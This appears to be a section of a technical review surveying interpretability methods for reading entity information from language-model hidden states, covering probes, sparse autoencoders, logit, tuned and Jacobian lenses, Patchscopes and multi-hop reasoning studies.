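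An informal LessWrong post, *I have been poking around with LLMs, and I found some results*, reports a similar depth for a different kind of meaning, such as whether an apple is edible. Probes recovered these properties best from layers 2 to 7 of the 28 layers in Llama-3.2-3b.

Meaning may also spread over several tokens. *Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge In Large Language Models* (2026) trained probes on Llama-based models to classify groups of drugs. The probes were almost perfect when given the sum of the states across a drug group's name, but much worse when given any single token's state, so the last token may not always collect all the information. However, the sum also gives the probe more information about which tokens the name contains, and that alone could help it identify the group.

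### Which entity a mention refers to

The name "Georgia" may refer to a particular country or a particular US state, whereas a word sense is a general category. In *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) tested whether hidden states distinguish entities that share a name and group different names for the same entity. They used about 160,000 sentences and five models: GPT-2, two sizes of Llama 2, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B.

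Their test works like precision and recall. They average the states for all mentions of an entity, say Joe Biden, and form a cluster around that average. Purity is the share of states in the cluster that come from mentions of Biden, and inverse purity is the share of all Biden mentions whose states fall inside the cluster. F1 combines the two. In an invented example, if a cluster contains ten states and eight of them come from the 16 mentions of Biden, purity is 0.8, inverse purity is 0.5 and F1 is 2 × 0.8 × 0.5 / 1.3, or about 0.62.

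Sakata and colleagues also fed each sentence to the model twice and took the name's hidden state from the second copy, where it can reflect the words that follow the name. The scores therefore measure what the models can represent after reading the whole sentence, and the state at an ordinary first mention may contain less information.

Distances are unreliable in high dimensions. Random vectors scored close to zero on this test in a few dimensions but almost perfectly in thousands. Sakata and colleagues therefore reduced the states to 20 dimensions, where Llama-2-7B still had an F1 of 0.90, only 3 percent below its score with all 4,096. They conclude that a small subspace holds most of the information that identifies entities. But they found the 20 dimensions with linear discriminant analysis, which uses the entity labels to choose directions that separate the groups, so the test involves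 some supervised training. The fairest comparison is with FastText, a set of fixed word vectors that they reduced in the same way, and the language models clearly beat it.

They then sorted the mentions by difficulty and summarized the F1 scores by the area under the curve. The models scored about 0.8 to 0.9 on names that can refer to several entities, and 0.66 to 0.8 on entities that go by several names. In Llama-2-7B, the score for ambiguous names rose from 0.38 at the embeddings to 0.87 at layer 8, by which point the two Georgias had separated. The score for entities with several names rose from 0.30 to 0.81 and then fell in later layers. F1 remained low when an entity's names were very dissimilar, at only 0.5 for the basketball team Saski Baskonia, also known as Taugrés.

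Answers were less consistent when hidden states were poorly separated. Sakata and colleagues asked Llama-2-7B when organizations were founded and where they had their headquarters, using several names for each organization. The most common answer accounted for 71 percent of responses when the names were similar and 39 percent when they were very different. They link the inconsistency to the poorly separated states, but unusual names are probably also rarer in the training text, which could cause both problems.

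### Recognizing names during generation

Popovič and Färber (2024), in *Embedded Named Entity Recognition using Probing Classifiers*, use probes to mark names and their types while a decoder generates text. One probe predicts a type, such as person or organization, from the hidden state at each token. A second uses attention weights to find where each name begins and ends.

A name's type may be unclear until its last token, as in "New York Film Festival", so Popovič and Färber apply the type predicted at that token to the whole name. On one validation set of news articles, this raised GPT-2 XL's F1 to 90 percent, from 71 percent when each token was classified separately. The method can't correct a type that becomes clear only after the name, as in "Harry Potter is a book title".

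With GPT-2 XL, the probes scored 85.1 percent on test data from the news articles and 79.3 percent on test data from a more varied collection. The best encoder systems trained specifically for the task scored 94.6 and 91.9 percent. The probes slowed generation by about 1 percent, while running a separate recognition model after every token slowed it by 44 percent. On text that GPT-2 XL had written itself, the system missed many more names. Popovič and Färber traced this entirely to the probe for name boundaries, and training that probe on generated text nearly removed the gap. The hidden states thus seem to encode entity types in much the same way in both kinds of text. For relations between entities, *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026), by the same pair, reports that probes do better on the outputs of individual attention heads.

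### Places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, trained ridge probes to predict latitude and longitude for places, and dates for people, creative works and news headlines. They used the hidden state at the last token of each name, with six datasets of roughly 20,000 to 40,000 names each. The table gives results for Llama 2, with R² measured 60 percent of the way through the layers. The last two columns use a different error measure. For Paris, the error is the share of all places whose predicted locations are closer to the real Paris than the predicted location for Paris is, so 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

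| Dataset | R², linear probe, 7B | R², linear probe, 70B | R², nonlinear probe, 70B | Error, 70B | Error with region or period held out, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.881 | 0.911 | 0.926 | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| US places | 0.799 | 0.864 | 0.869 | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City places | 0.219 | 0.359 | 0.312 | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | 0.785 | 0.835 | 0.839 | 0.115 | 0.119 |
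| Songs, films and books | 0.788 | 0.885 | 0.884 | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| News headlines | 0.564 | 0.746 | 0.739 | 0.182 | 0.200 |

Nonlinear probes did little better than linear ones, and sometimes worse, so a weighted sum recovers nearly all the information these probes could find. Accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then leveled off. Asking for the location in the prompt made almost no difference, which suggests that the model adds this information to the state whenever it reads the name. However, putting ten random tokens before the name lowered accuracy.

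The last two columns address the possibility that the map is in the probe rather than the model. If the states contained only a yes-or-no feature for each country, a probe could learn to multiply each feature by that country's coordinates. It would then place every French town in the middle of France, but its R² for the world could still be high. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore left whole countries out of the probe's training data. If the states encoded only separate country features, the probe would be unable to locate the countries left out.

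When a country was left out of the probe's training data, errors for world places more than doubled but stayed far below chance. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction relative to the others, but at the wrong coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has learned spatial features and that the probe memorizes how to convert them into latitude and longitude. Broader features, such as membership in a continent, could produce the same result. The evidence for dates is stronger, since leaving out a century or a decade barely changed the errors.

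Some place names also include part of the location that the probe is meant to predict. About a quarter of the places in the world dataset came with a state or province, as in "Dallas County, Iowa". Gurnee and Tegmark changed this to "Iowa's Dallas County" so that the probe would not read the vector at "Iowa". But the last token can still attend to "Iowa", so the probe may recover a location given in the text. A good prediction for these places is therefore not clear evidence that the model recalled the location.

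They also looked for single neurons aligned with the probe's directions. In Llama-2-7B, setting one such neuron to different values changed the decade the model predicted for a famous song, a film and a book. This connects the probed direction to the model's output, but only in three examples.

### How much a model knows about an entity

Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, trained a probe to predict the share of questions about an entity that a model would answer correctly. They gave the model only "This document describes" followed by the entity's name, and averaged the hidden states of the name's last token from three layers about three quarters of the way up the model. The probe computes σ(θ · z), where z is the averaged state after rescaling, θ is a vector of learned weights, and σ is the sigmoid function, which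 keeps the result between 0 and 1.

The data covered 3,472 entities with about five questions each, and no entity appeared in both the training and test sets. Across six models, including GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 13B, the probe's predictions correlated with actual accuracy at 0.58 to 0.68. The squared correlations imply that the probe accounted for about 34 to 46 percent of the variation between entities. Probes trained on short questions also predicted how accurate the models' biographies would be, with a correlation of about 0.6. The probe gives one score for the whole entity, so it can't show whether the model knows a particular fact, such as which military academy Napoleon attended.

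### Memorization and frequency

Testing on unseen names rules out the simplest form of memorization. A probe that had only stored a label for each training name could only guess at new ones, like the perfect memorizer in the control task. But an unseen name can still contain clues it shares with training names. "Riverside County" resembles the names of other American counties, and an Italian-sounding name suggests Italy. *E-BERT* raised this objection against LAMA. Leaving entire countries out of the training data is a stricter test because it removes many of these shared clues.

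A control task can also test for one suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to predict which states from a chain of reasoning would help when copied into another run. Earlier states helped more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The paper therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. The real probes scored higher than the controls by an average of 0.28 and 0.26, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Shuffling labels among equally common names could similarly test whether entity probes rely on name frequency.

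Models usually know more about famous things, so frequency is the obvious rival explanation for Gottesman and Geva's result. They compared their probe with the number of views of each entity's Wikipedia page, which correlated with accuracy at only 0.25 to 0.32. Raw page views are a weak baseline, however, because a few pages get an enormous share of them. When they used a logarithmic scale with cutoffs, the correlation for biographies by Vicuna 13B, a chat model based on Llama, rose to 0.65, against 0.66 for the probe. The probe's correlation was still higher for the other models and for the question-answering task.

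The researchers' stronger evidence that the probe detects more than an entity's fame comes from changing the model, which leaves the fame unchanged. They trained Llama 2 7B further on Wikipedia paragraphs about one entity at a time, for 20 entities. On average, accuracy on that entity rose by 0.16 and the original probe's score rose by 0.18. The probe must therefore respond to something other than the name's general fame, though it could still be measuring how often this model has seen the name.

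The extra training also made the model worse at questions about other entities, but the probe's scores for those entities hardly changed. For 85 of them, accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.24 while the average score rose from 0.46 to 0.49. The information was still in the states, but the later layers had stopped using it properly. When Gottesman and Geva took the subject's states from an intermediate layer and inserted them near the top of the model, skipping most of the later layers, accuracy returned almost to its original level.

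### Known and unknown entities

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for a simpler signal, whether the model recognizes a name, and then tested whether that signal affects the model's behavior. They used sparse autoencoders instead of ordinary probes, mainly on Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild hidden states from a large set of directions, using only a few at a time. It first turns a state x into a longer list of numbers, a(x), most of which are zero. It then reconstructs the state as a weighted sum:

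x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b

Each dⱼ is a learned direction, each aⱼ (called a latent) measures how strongly that direction is present, and b is a constant vector. Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty for every nonzero latent. Training uses no labels such as "known" or "unknown", so the autoencoder can't learn to predict them. Researchers work out afterward what each latent responds to, and many latents seem to respond to a single recognizable concept.

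Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They labeled an entity known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and they dropped the rest. They then scored each latent by the share of known entities that activated it at the last token of the name, minus the share of unknown entities that did. A latent active for 90 percent of known names and 5 percent of unknown names would score 0.85. With so many latents, some will separate the two groups by chance, so they selected the latents with the highest minimum score across the four entity types.

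The best latents came from the middle layers and distinguished known from unknown entities across all four entity types. One was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", another on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The unknown-entity latents were also more active on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. These results don't show whether the latents track having facts about an entity or having seen its name often, because the two usually go together.

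To test what the directions do, Ferrando and colleagues steered the chat version of Gemma 2 2B by adding a multiple of one direction to the states at the name's last token and at the tokens that close the user's message. They used 100 questions about unknown entities for each entity type, some of which the model declined to answer even without steering, and repeated the test with ten random latents for comparison. Adding the unknown-entity direction made the model decline almost every time, and also made it decline to answer a question about a well-known basketball player. Adding the known-entity direction reduced refusals only slightly, but in one example it led the model to invent facts about a nonexistent player named Wilson Brown.

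The added vectors were about twice as long as the states, so the model may have been operating well outside its normal range. A second test avoids this problem. Ferrando and colleagues altered the weights so that no component could write along the unknown-entity direction, and refusals fell sharply. Together, the two tests show that the direction affects refusal. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Steering also changed the model's answer when it was asked directly whether it was sure it knew an entity, but this effect was much smaller.

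*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), reports a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. According to IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*, Claude declined by default to answer unfamiliar questions, and features for known entities overrode that default. It declined to answer a question about Michael Batkin, a made-up person. When the researchers added a signal of familiarity to its internal states, it gave plausible but false details about him.

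## Reading hidden states with the model's own weights

The logit lens applies the model's own output matrix to an intermediate state. It needs no training, so it cannot learn the answer from labels, as a probe can. But the output matrix only has to work on final states, so most of the methods below first try to convert earlier states into a form it can use.

### The logit lens

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, applied GPT-2 XL's output matrix directly to its intermediate states:

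lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(h))

Here h is the state at one position after one layer, norm is the model's final normalization step, and W_U is the output matrix. As Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) point out in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, the logit lens in effect sets everything the later layers add to h to zero.

The blog post used the abstract of the GPT-3 paper as a test text. After "an aut", the top token was "oreceptor" (as in "autoreceptor") in some layers and the correct "oregressive" in later ones. After "model with 175", an intermediate reading was "million", the model's final prediction was a comma, and the actual next word was "billion". The earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense such as "Garland", but by the middle layers the model's final top choice was usually among the leading candidates.

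The readings rarely resembled the token at that position. So at a name, the logit lens mostly gives predictions of what comes next, which may include facts about the thing named. Geva and colleagues measured the presence of such facts with the attributes rate, which counts how many of the top tokens at a subject are plausible attributes of it.

The architecture doesn't guarantee that the logit lens will work. As nostalgebraist observes, a model could rotate its vectors at every layer and still perform the same computation, but the logit lens would produce gibberish. The post suggests that GPT-2 keeps roughly the same coordinates from layer to layer because each layer only adds to the state and because training favors many small changes over a few large ones.

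### Correcting for the layer

Other models were harder to read. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. In BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, the top token in more than half the layers was often the input token. Belrose and colleagues identify two reasons for these failures.

One reason is that the later layers' additions don't average out to zero, so leaving them out shifts every reading in the same direction. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens favored some tokens over others regardless of the text. The gap between its average predictions and the model's was 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By the same measure, the gap between the final predictions of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, two models of very different sizes, is only 0.0068 bits. The other reason is that the states are represented differently at different layers. A few dimensions have very large values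 at some layers and not others, and even without those dimensions, the directions along which the states vary change with depth.

The tuned lens corrects for both with a trained matrix A and a constant vector b for each layer:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(A·h + b))

The vector b stands in for the missing average, and A converts the layer's coordinates into those of the final layer. Belrose and colleagues froze the model and trained A and b to make the result match the model's final probabilities. Because the target is the model's prediction and not the true answer, this training doesn't reward the lens for learning facts that the model lacks. On the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, the tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens at every depth. Removing the directions that most influenced the tuned lens also tended to change the model's output disproportionately, so the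 lens relies at least partly on information that the model uses.

However, a lens trained to predict the final answer as early as possible is not trained to show the steps before that answer.

### Decoding one relation at a time

A hidden state at "Miles Davis" might hold his instrument, birthplace and occupation, but the logit lens and tuned lens each give a single list of tokens for all three. In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) instead looked for a separate map for each relation, such as "plays the instrument".

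Let s be the state at the last subject token in an intermediate layer, and let F(s) be the final state from which the model predicts the object. F includes everything the model does in between, so it is far from linear. But any smooth function is nearly linear over a small enough range. Near a known subject s₀,

F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + J·(s − s₀) = J·s + b, where b = F(s₀) − J·s₀

J is the Jacobian, a matrix of slopes. Each entry gives the change in one output number per small change in one input number. In one dimension, if s₀ = 2, F(s₀) = 5 and the slope is 3, then b = −1 and the approximation at s = 2.5 is 6.5.

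Hernandez and colleagues computed J and b for eight subjects of a relation and averaged them. They found that the averaged slopes understate how much the output changes from one subject to the next, so they multiplied J by a constant β greater than 1:

object state ≈ β·J·s + b

Without this scaling, the part of the formula common to all subjects dominates, and the map returns much the same object for each of them, according to *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026).

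The main experiments used GPT-J and 47 relations, covering facts, common sense, word forms and social biases. Hernandez and colleagues kept only the examples that GPT-J completed correctly, then measured how often the map's top token for a new subject matched GPT-J's, which they call faithfulness. For 48 percent of the relations, the map matched GPT-J for a majority of subjects. It did better than a linear regression trained on the same number of examples, and much better than the logit lens, which applies the output matrix directly to s.

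The same method applied to the subject's embedding also did poorly, so the early layers must add something that the map needs. This makes it less likely that the map relies on word identity alone. However, its output could still be a guess based on the full name, because the embedding of a name's last token contains nothing about the tokens before it.

The clearest failure was "company CEO", where none of the linear methods exceeded 6 percent, although GPT-J correctly named 69 CEOs. The relation between a tool and the task it performs also fit badly. Rohweder and colleagues found a similar spread in the newer OLMo-3-7B, where the map agreed with the model on 87.5 percent of countries' capitals but only 7.5 percent of people's fathers. Where the map fits badly, the model produces its answer in a way that a single linear map doesn't capture. The hidden state at the name may still contain the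 fact in another form.

Hernandez and colleagues also used the map in reverse. To make GPT-J answer "guitar" for Miles Davis, they added J⁻¹·(o′ − o) to Davis's subject state, where o is Davis's object state and o′ is that of Cat Stevens, a guitarist. In practice, they used an approximate inverse. Such edits could change the model's answer, which is evidence that the map describes something the model does, not just a correlation.

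Both papers score only the first token of the object, which can overstate success. When asked where people studied, OLMo-3-7B began its answer with "University" for 54 of 91 people. A map that always produces "University" would count as faithful in those 54 cases without identifying any institution.

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens uses the same derivatives but drops the relation. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed it at Anthropic, mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and repeated important tests on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5. For each layer, they computed

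J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), over prompts and over positions t and t′ ≥ t

The derivative measures how a small change to the state at position t affects the final-layer state at t′, which may be the same position or a later one. The average runs over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each, so it keeps the effects a state tends to have in general and cancels those specific to one text. The reading is then

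lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J·h))

Replacing J with the identity matrix gives the logit lens. Because J includes effects on later positions, the top tokens are words that the state makes the model more likely to produce at some point, not just as the next token.

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the intermediate layers, though the word occurs in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Sonnet 4.5 had to copy a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2, the lens gave "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven". For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens on Opus 4.5 gave 21, 42 and 49, in the order the calculation requires. For a Chinese question about the opposite of "small", it showed the English word "big" in the intermediate layers before the Chinese answer. Neuronpedia, an interactive site for exploring models' internal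 states, now offers the lens for open models and demonstrates it on Qwen with the spider question.

To test whether the model uses these concepts, Gurnee and colleagues swapped them. The lens gives each token its own direction. They measured how strongly the state pointed along the "spider" and "ant" directions, then exchanged the two amounts and left the rest unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions of this kind, the swap produced the answer matching the new concept 54 percent of the time in Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

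Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answers did, by a median of about 17 percent, so the model seems to use the concept before it has an answer. This is evidence against the possibility that the "spider" direction contains some "8" and that swapping it changes the answer directly.

A related test replaced one concept in several questions. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the capital, language and continent the model gave. Across 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, 76 swaps succeeded, and 101 did at double strength. Countries worked best and number words worst. Failures were most common where the lens had barely detected the original concept before the swap, which suggests that the model was representing it some other way.

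For factual knowledge, the most informative experiment removed the ten strongest lens directions at each position, except those for tokens the model was about to output. Removing them at enough layers cut Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero but hardly changed its scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. On TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the fact itself, its score fell well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5. The lens therefore picks up information that matters for some uses of a fact and not others.

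The paper's title refers to a neuroscience theory in which the brain makes a small selection of its contents available to many processes at once. The readings and swaps don't depend on that comparison. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* agrees that the lens finds something significant inside models but warns that it is easy to read too much into analysis done after the fact. The lens's matrix is an average over text, and Elie notes in *J-space, open models*, a set of informal experiments run largely by an AI agent, that it changes with the text used. Gurnee and colleagues tried several restrictions on the text and positions they averaged over, and none improved the lens meaningfully.

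### Why some relations are easier to decode

Rohweder and colleagues used a version of the Jacobian lens to ask why a country's capital can be decoded so much better than a person's father. They put each name into the neutral prompt "{} is known for" and averaged the derivatives over other entities of the same type, such as other countries. They then applied this lens, which had no information about the relation being tested, to the subject's state and recorded how highly it ranked the answer that the model gives when asked about that relation.

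Across 28 relations in OLMo-3-7B, this ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the faithfulness of the linear maps. On this account, a relation decodes well when the answer is already prominent in the subject's state before the model reads a question. The model's free-form descriptions give this some support. It mentioned the right country for 96 percent of cities but named the right father for only 11 percent of people.

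The map for the gender associated with a first name was more faithful than the lens score predicted, probably because there were only two possible answers. The maps for fathers, mothers and CEOs, which had hundreds of possible answers, were less faithful than predicted. Rohweder and colleagues chose the layer and β for each relation using the same subjects they scored, so the faithfulness figures are somewhat inflated.

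### The methods on one prompt

Gurnee and colleagues compared the three general lenses on a question whose answer is "red" and which requires the unstated intermediate step "Mars". The table also includes linear relation decoding, which they didn't run on this prompt. Depths are percentages of the way through the model.

| Method | What it multiplies the state by before the output matrix | Top tokens on the Mars question | What it tends to miss |
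|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Nothing | Fragments such as "vah" below 58 percent, then "Mars" and "red" | Content in earlier layers |
| Tuned lens | A matrix trained to match the final prediction, plus a constant | "red" from 38 percent onward | Intermediate steps |
| Jacobian lens | The average derivative over 1,000 passages | "color", then "Mars", then "red" | Concepts without a single-token name |
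| Linear relation decoding | The average derivative over eight examples of one relation, plus a constant | Not tested; a map for "has the color" would look for "red" | Other relations, and facts the model decodes nonlinearly |

"Mars" appeared in the tuned lens, but the eventual answer pushed it to lower ranks. In the first third of the model, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came almost entirely from the constant b, which is the same for every input. Its better predictions there therefore reflect what the model usually outputs and very little of the particular state's contents.

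On six larger sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts, the Jacobian lens found more of those concepts than either alternative, although its lead over the logit lens on two-step questions was modest. It was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token through most of the network, and the tuned lens was the best. Finding concepts matters more for studying what a state contains about Mars, while predicting the next token matters more for identifying when the model's answer is settled.

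### What an empty reading means

All of these methods end by applying the output matrix, so they can only show content that matches individual tokens. If the answer is Bellevue, the closest token in GPT-2 XL's vocabulary is "Bellev", and for an unstated "photosynthesis" the Jacobian lens gave only "phot". An abstract concept may have no token at all. The reading is also an unordered list. Finding "spider", "legs" and "eight" together doesn't show how they are related, so even a full reading can't establish that a state contains a subject-relation-object triple.

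The lens cannot show most of a state. Gurnee and colleagues built vectors for individual concepts by averaging the model's states on prompts about them, and found that a small set of lens directions accounted for only 6 to 7 percent of the variance in a typical vector. Swapping that part put the new concept among the model's top five outputs in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent for swapping the remainder. The remainder still affects what the model writes, though. When the model was given a passage in Spanish, replacing "Spanish" with "French" in the lens changed the language it named and changed its example of a famous author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish.

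An experiment on line lengths shows that a model can use information that the lens misses. Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with fixed-width lines and broke its own lines at about the right column, yet no numbers appeared in the lens readings. Swapping the lens directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties did not change where it broke the line. When asked how long the line was, the model answered 46, and numbers appeared in the readings at 20 positions. The same swap then changed its answer to 65.

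## Having a language model write out what a state contains

The logit lens and similar methods return single tokens, but most names are longer. Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, found that Pythia's tokenizer splits 87 percent of the names in a set of news articles into two or more tokens. The single token "New" could stand for New York, New Zealand or *New Scientist*. Language models can write whole names and sentences, so researchers have tried inserting a hidden state into a language model and having it write out what the state contains. The resulting text is easy to read, but some of it may come from the model that wrote it rather than from the state.

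### Moving a state into another prompt

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, introduced a way to do this without any training. Suppose a researcher wants to know what the state at "Wales" in "Diana, Princess of Wales" represents after layer 6. She runs the name through the model and saves that state. She then runs a second prompt, which lists a few other subjects, each with a short description, and ends with a placeholder, "x". When the second run reaches a chosen layer, she replaces the state at "x" with the saved one:

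h′(ℓ*, x) ← f(h(ℓ, Wales))

Here h is a state in the first run, h′ is a state in the second, ℓ and ℓ* are the two layers, and f is an optional transformation. The model then continues the second run and writes a description, treating "x" as a subject like the others. Nothing else from the first prompt reaches the second run, so any information the description takes from that prompt must come through this vector. If the researcher inserts the state after the last layer, the method reduces to the logit lens.

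Ghandeharioun and colleagues had Vicuna 13B describe, layer by layer, its internal state at the word "Wales" in "Diana, Princess of Wales". Given the state from layer 1 or 2, the model described a country in the United Kingdom. From layer 4 it described a title held by queens, and from layer 5 the title of the wife of the Prince of Wales. It did not describe Diana herself until layer 6, when it gave her dates and her marriage to Prince Charles. The state apparently incorporates more distant words of the name at higher layers. Across 400 popular and obscure subjects, the descriptions became more similar to Wikipedia's over about the first five layers, and they were much better for the popular subjects.

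However, the state may not have contained Diana's dates. Once the state identifies her, Vicuna's remaining layers can supply them. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that the computation after the patch can add information, and they claim only that the method shows what the model can decode from a state with the help of that computation.

Patchscopes compares its method with linear probes on 12 relations in GPT-J. To extract a company's CEO, for instance, it puts the company's state into a prompt that asks for a CEO. The method did significantly better than the probes on six relations and significantly worse on one. For CEOs, it scored 48 percent and the probe scored 5 percent. The linear maps of Hernandez and colleagues had also failed on CEOs in the same model. But GPT-J could have recognized the company from the state and then recalled the CEO as it would for an ordinary question.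 The result therefore shows that the state identifies the company, but not whether it already contained the CEO's name. The scoring also favored Patchscopes, because an answer counted if it appeared within 20 tokens after a patch into any layer, while the probe gave only one answer.

SelfIE, which Chen, Vondrick and Mao published in the same year, also inserts a state into a prompt and has the model explain that state in free text.

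### Regenerating a name from one state

Free descriptions are hard to score. Morand and colleagues therefore asked for nothing but the name, which is either right or wrong. They gave the model just two input vectors, in the places where token embeddings normally go. One was the state at the name's last token. The other was a task vector θ, which they trained to make the model write the name, by maximizing

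Σ log P(name | state, θ)

The sum is over the training names, and the model's weights stay fixed. Each layer has a single task vector shared by every name, so the vector has little room to store particular answers.

Morand and colleagues tested the method on names from CoNLL-2003, a standard collection of news articles, using Pythia models and three models from Microsoft's Phi family. The best models, Pythia 6.9B, Phi-2 and Phi-3, reproduced up to 65 percent of the names exactly. As a control, they replaced the names with random three-token sequences from the same data and trained new task vectors. Phi-2 reproduced only 9 percent of these sequences, so its states do not preserve all recent tokens equally well.

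In a second version of the test, the model could also see the original text, so it only had to find the right token and copy it along with the two before it. Phi-2 reproduced 93 percent of the names but only 19 percent of the random sequences. Morand and colleagues conclude that models have specific mechanisms for handling entities, but part of the difference is probably due to names being more predictable than random sequences.

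Some of the 65 percent must be guesswork. Phi-2 already reproduced 33 percent of the names from the embedding of the last token, before any layer had processed it. Only about 13 percent of the names are single tokens in Pythia's tokenization, so in many cases the model must have guessed the beginning of the name. The score rose to 64 percent in the middle layers, and that increase reflects information the layers had gathered from earlier tokens.

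A name's frequency in the Pile, Pythia's training text, affected the results more than the name's length did. For frequent names, the last token's state in the middle layers was usually enough to regenerate the whole name. For rarer names it often was not, although the model could still copy them when they appeared in the context. This counts against the common assumption that the last token holds the whole name. The model doesn't need to store every token there, because attention can retrieve them from earlier positions.

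The failures don't mean that the state lacked information about which thing the name referred to. Wrong answers tended to be close in meaning to the right ones, and the scoring would count "New York City" as an error for "NYC". Averaging the states over all the tokens of a name made the name easier to regenerate, but the average did worse than the last token's state when Morand and colleagues trained a linear map from landmarks to their countries. The last token's state may therefore be an incomplete record of how a name is written and still be the better place to look for facts about the thing named.

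Morand and colleagues also applied their task vectors to tokens outside names, a use they call the Entity Lens. For the text "The City of Lights iconic landmark", Phi-2 produced "Paris" from the state at "Lights" and "Eiffel Tower" from the last-layer state at "landmark". Neither name occurs in the text.

### The unstated middle of a two-step question

In the two-step question "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the unstated middle entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. If a model takes both steps, its intermediate states should contain information about Lennon.

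Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, looked for such middle entities in Llama 2 with the logit lens. For example, they changed "Thriller" to "Superstition" in a question about the singer's mother and checked whether this raised the score for the first token of "Stevie Wonder". Such changes raised the middle entity's score in about 70 percent of cases, against 50 percent by chance. In 60 percent of cases, artificially boosting that score made the model's answer more consistent with its answer to a question that named the person. Both effects occurred together in about 40 percent of cases, against 25 percent by chance. The evidence is clearly better for the first step, identifying the middle entity, than for the second, using it to answer the question. The measure covers only the first token of a name, so it can't distinguish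 Stevie Wonder from Stevie Nicks.

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, used Patchscopes to read out whole names. They built 82,020 two-step questions, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", and removed those that each model could answer by a shortcut. They dropped this question, for example, if the model also answered "Yoko Ono" to "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is". They then looked for Lennon in the state at "Imagine", where his description ends, and for Ono in the state at the final token. The table covers questions that the model answered correctly and gives the average layer at which each name first appeared.

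| Model | Layers in model | Middle entity found at end of description | Layer | Answer found at final token | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 56% | 8.9 | 73% | 16.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 49% | 7.7 | 71% | 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 46% | 8.9 | 74% | 13.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 63% | 27.1 | 86% | 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 75% | 5.4 | 80% | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 73% | 5.0 | 77% | 13.5 |

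The middle entity appeared before the answer in every model. It was readable in 41 to 78 percent of the questions that a model got wrong despite answering correctly about each fact separately. Biran and colleagues suggest that the model identifies Lennon too late, when too few layers remain to look up his spouse. The timing partly supports this, since the middle entity appeared later on wrong answers than on correct ones in four of the six models, but slightly earlier in the other two.

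They tested the idea by copying a state from a later layer back into an earlier layer at the same position, so that it went through the layers in between a second time. For 32 to 66 percent of the wrong answers, depending on the model and position, at least one such copy produced the right answer. A model with 32 layers has almost 500 possible pairs of layers, so some of these successes may be luck.

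The same experiment gives a reason to doubt the Patchscopes readings. If extra passes through the layers can complete an unfinished step, the run that describes a state may complete one too. The state at "Imagine" might represent only "the performer of this song", and the describing run could work out that this is Lennon. In that case, the layers in the table are too early. The logit lens avoids this problem because it allows no further computation. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) used it on a model trained on two-step facts and could read the middle entity by layer 5, where the paper places the transition to the second step. This supports the order that Biran and colleagues found, though in a model trained for the task.

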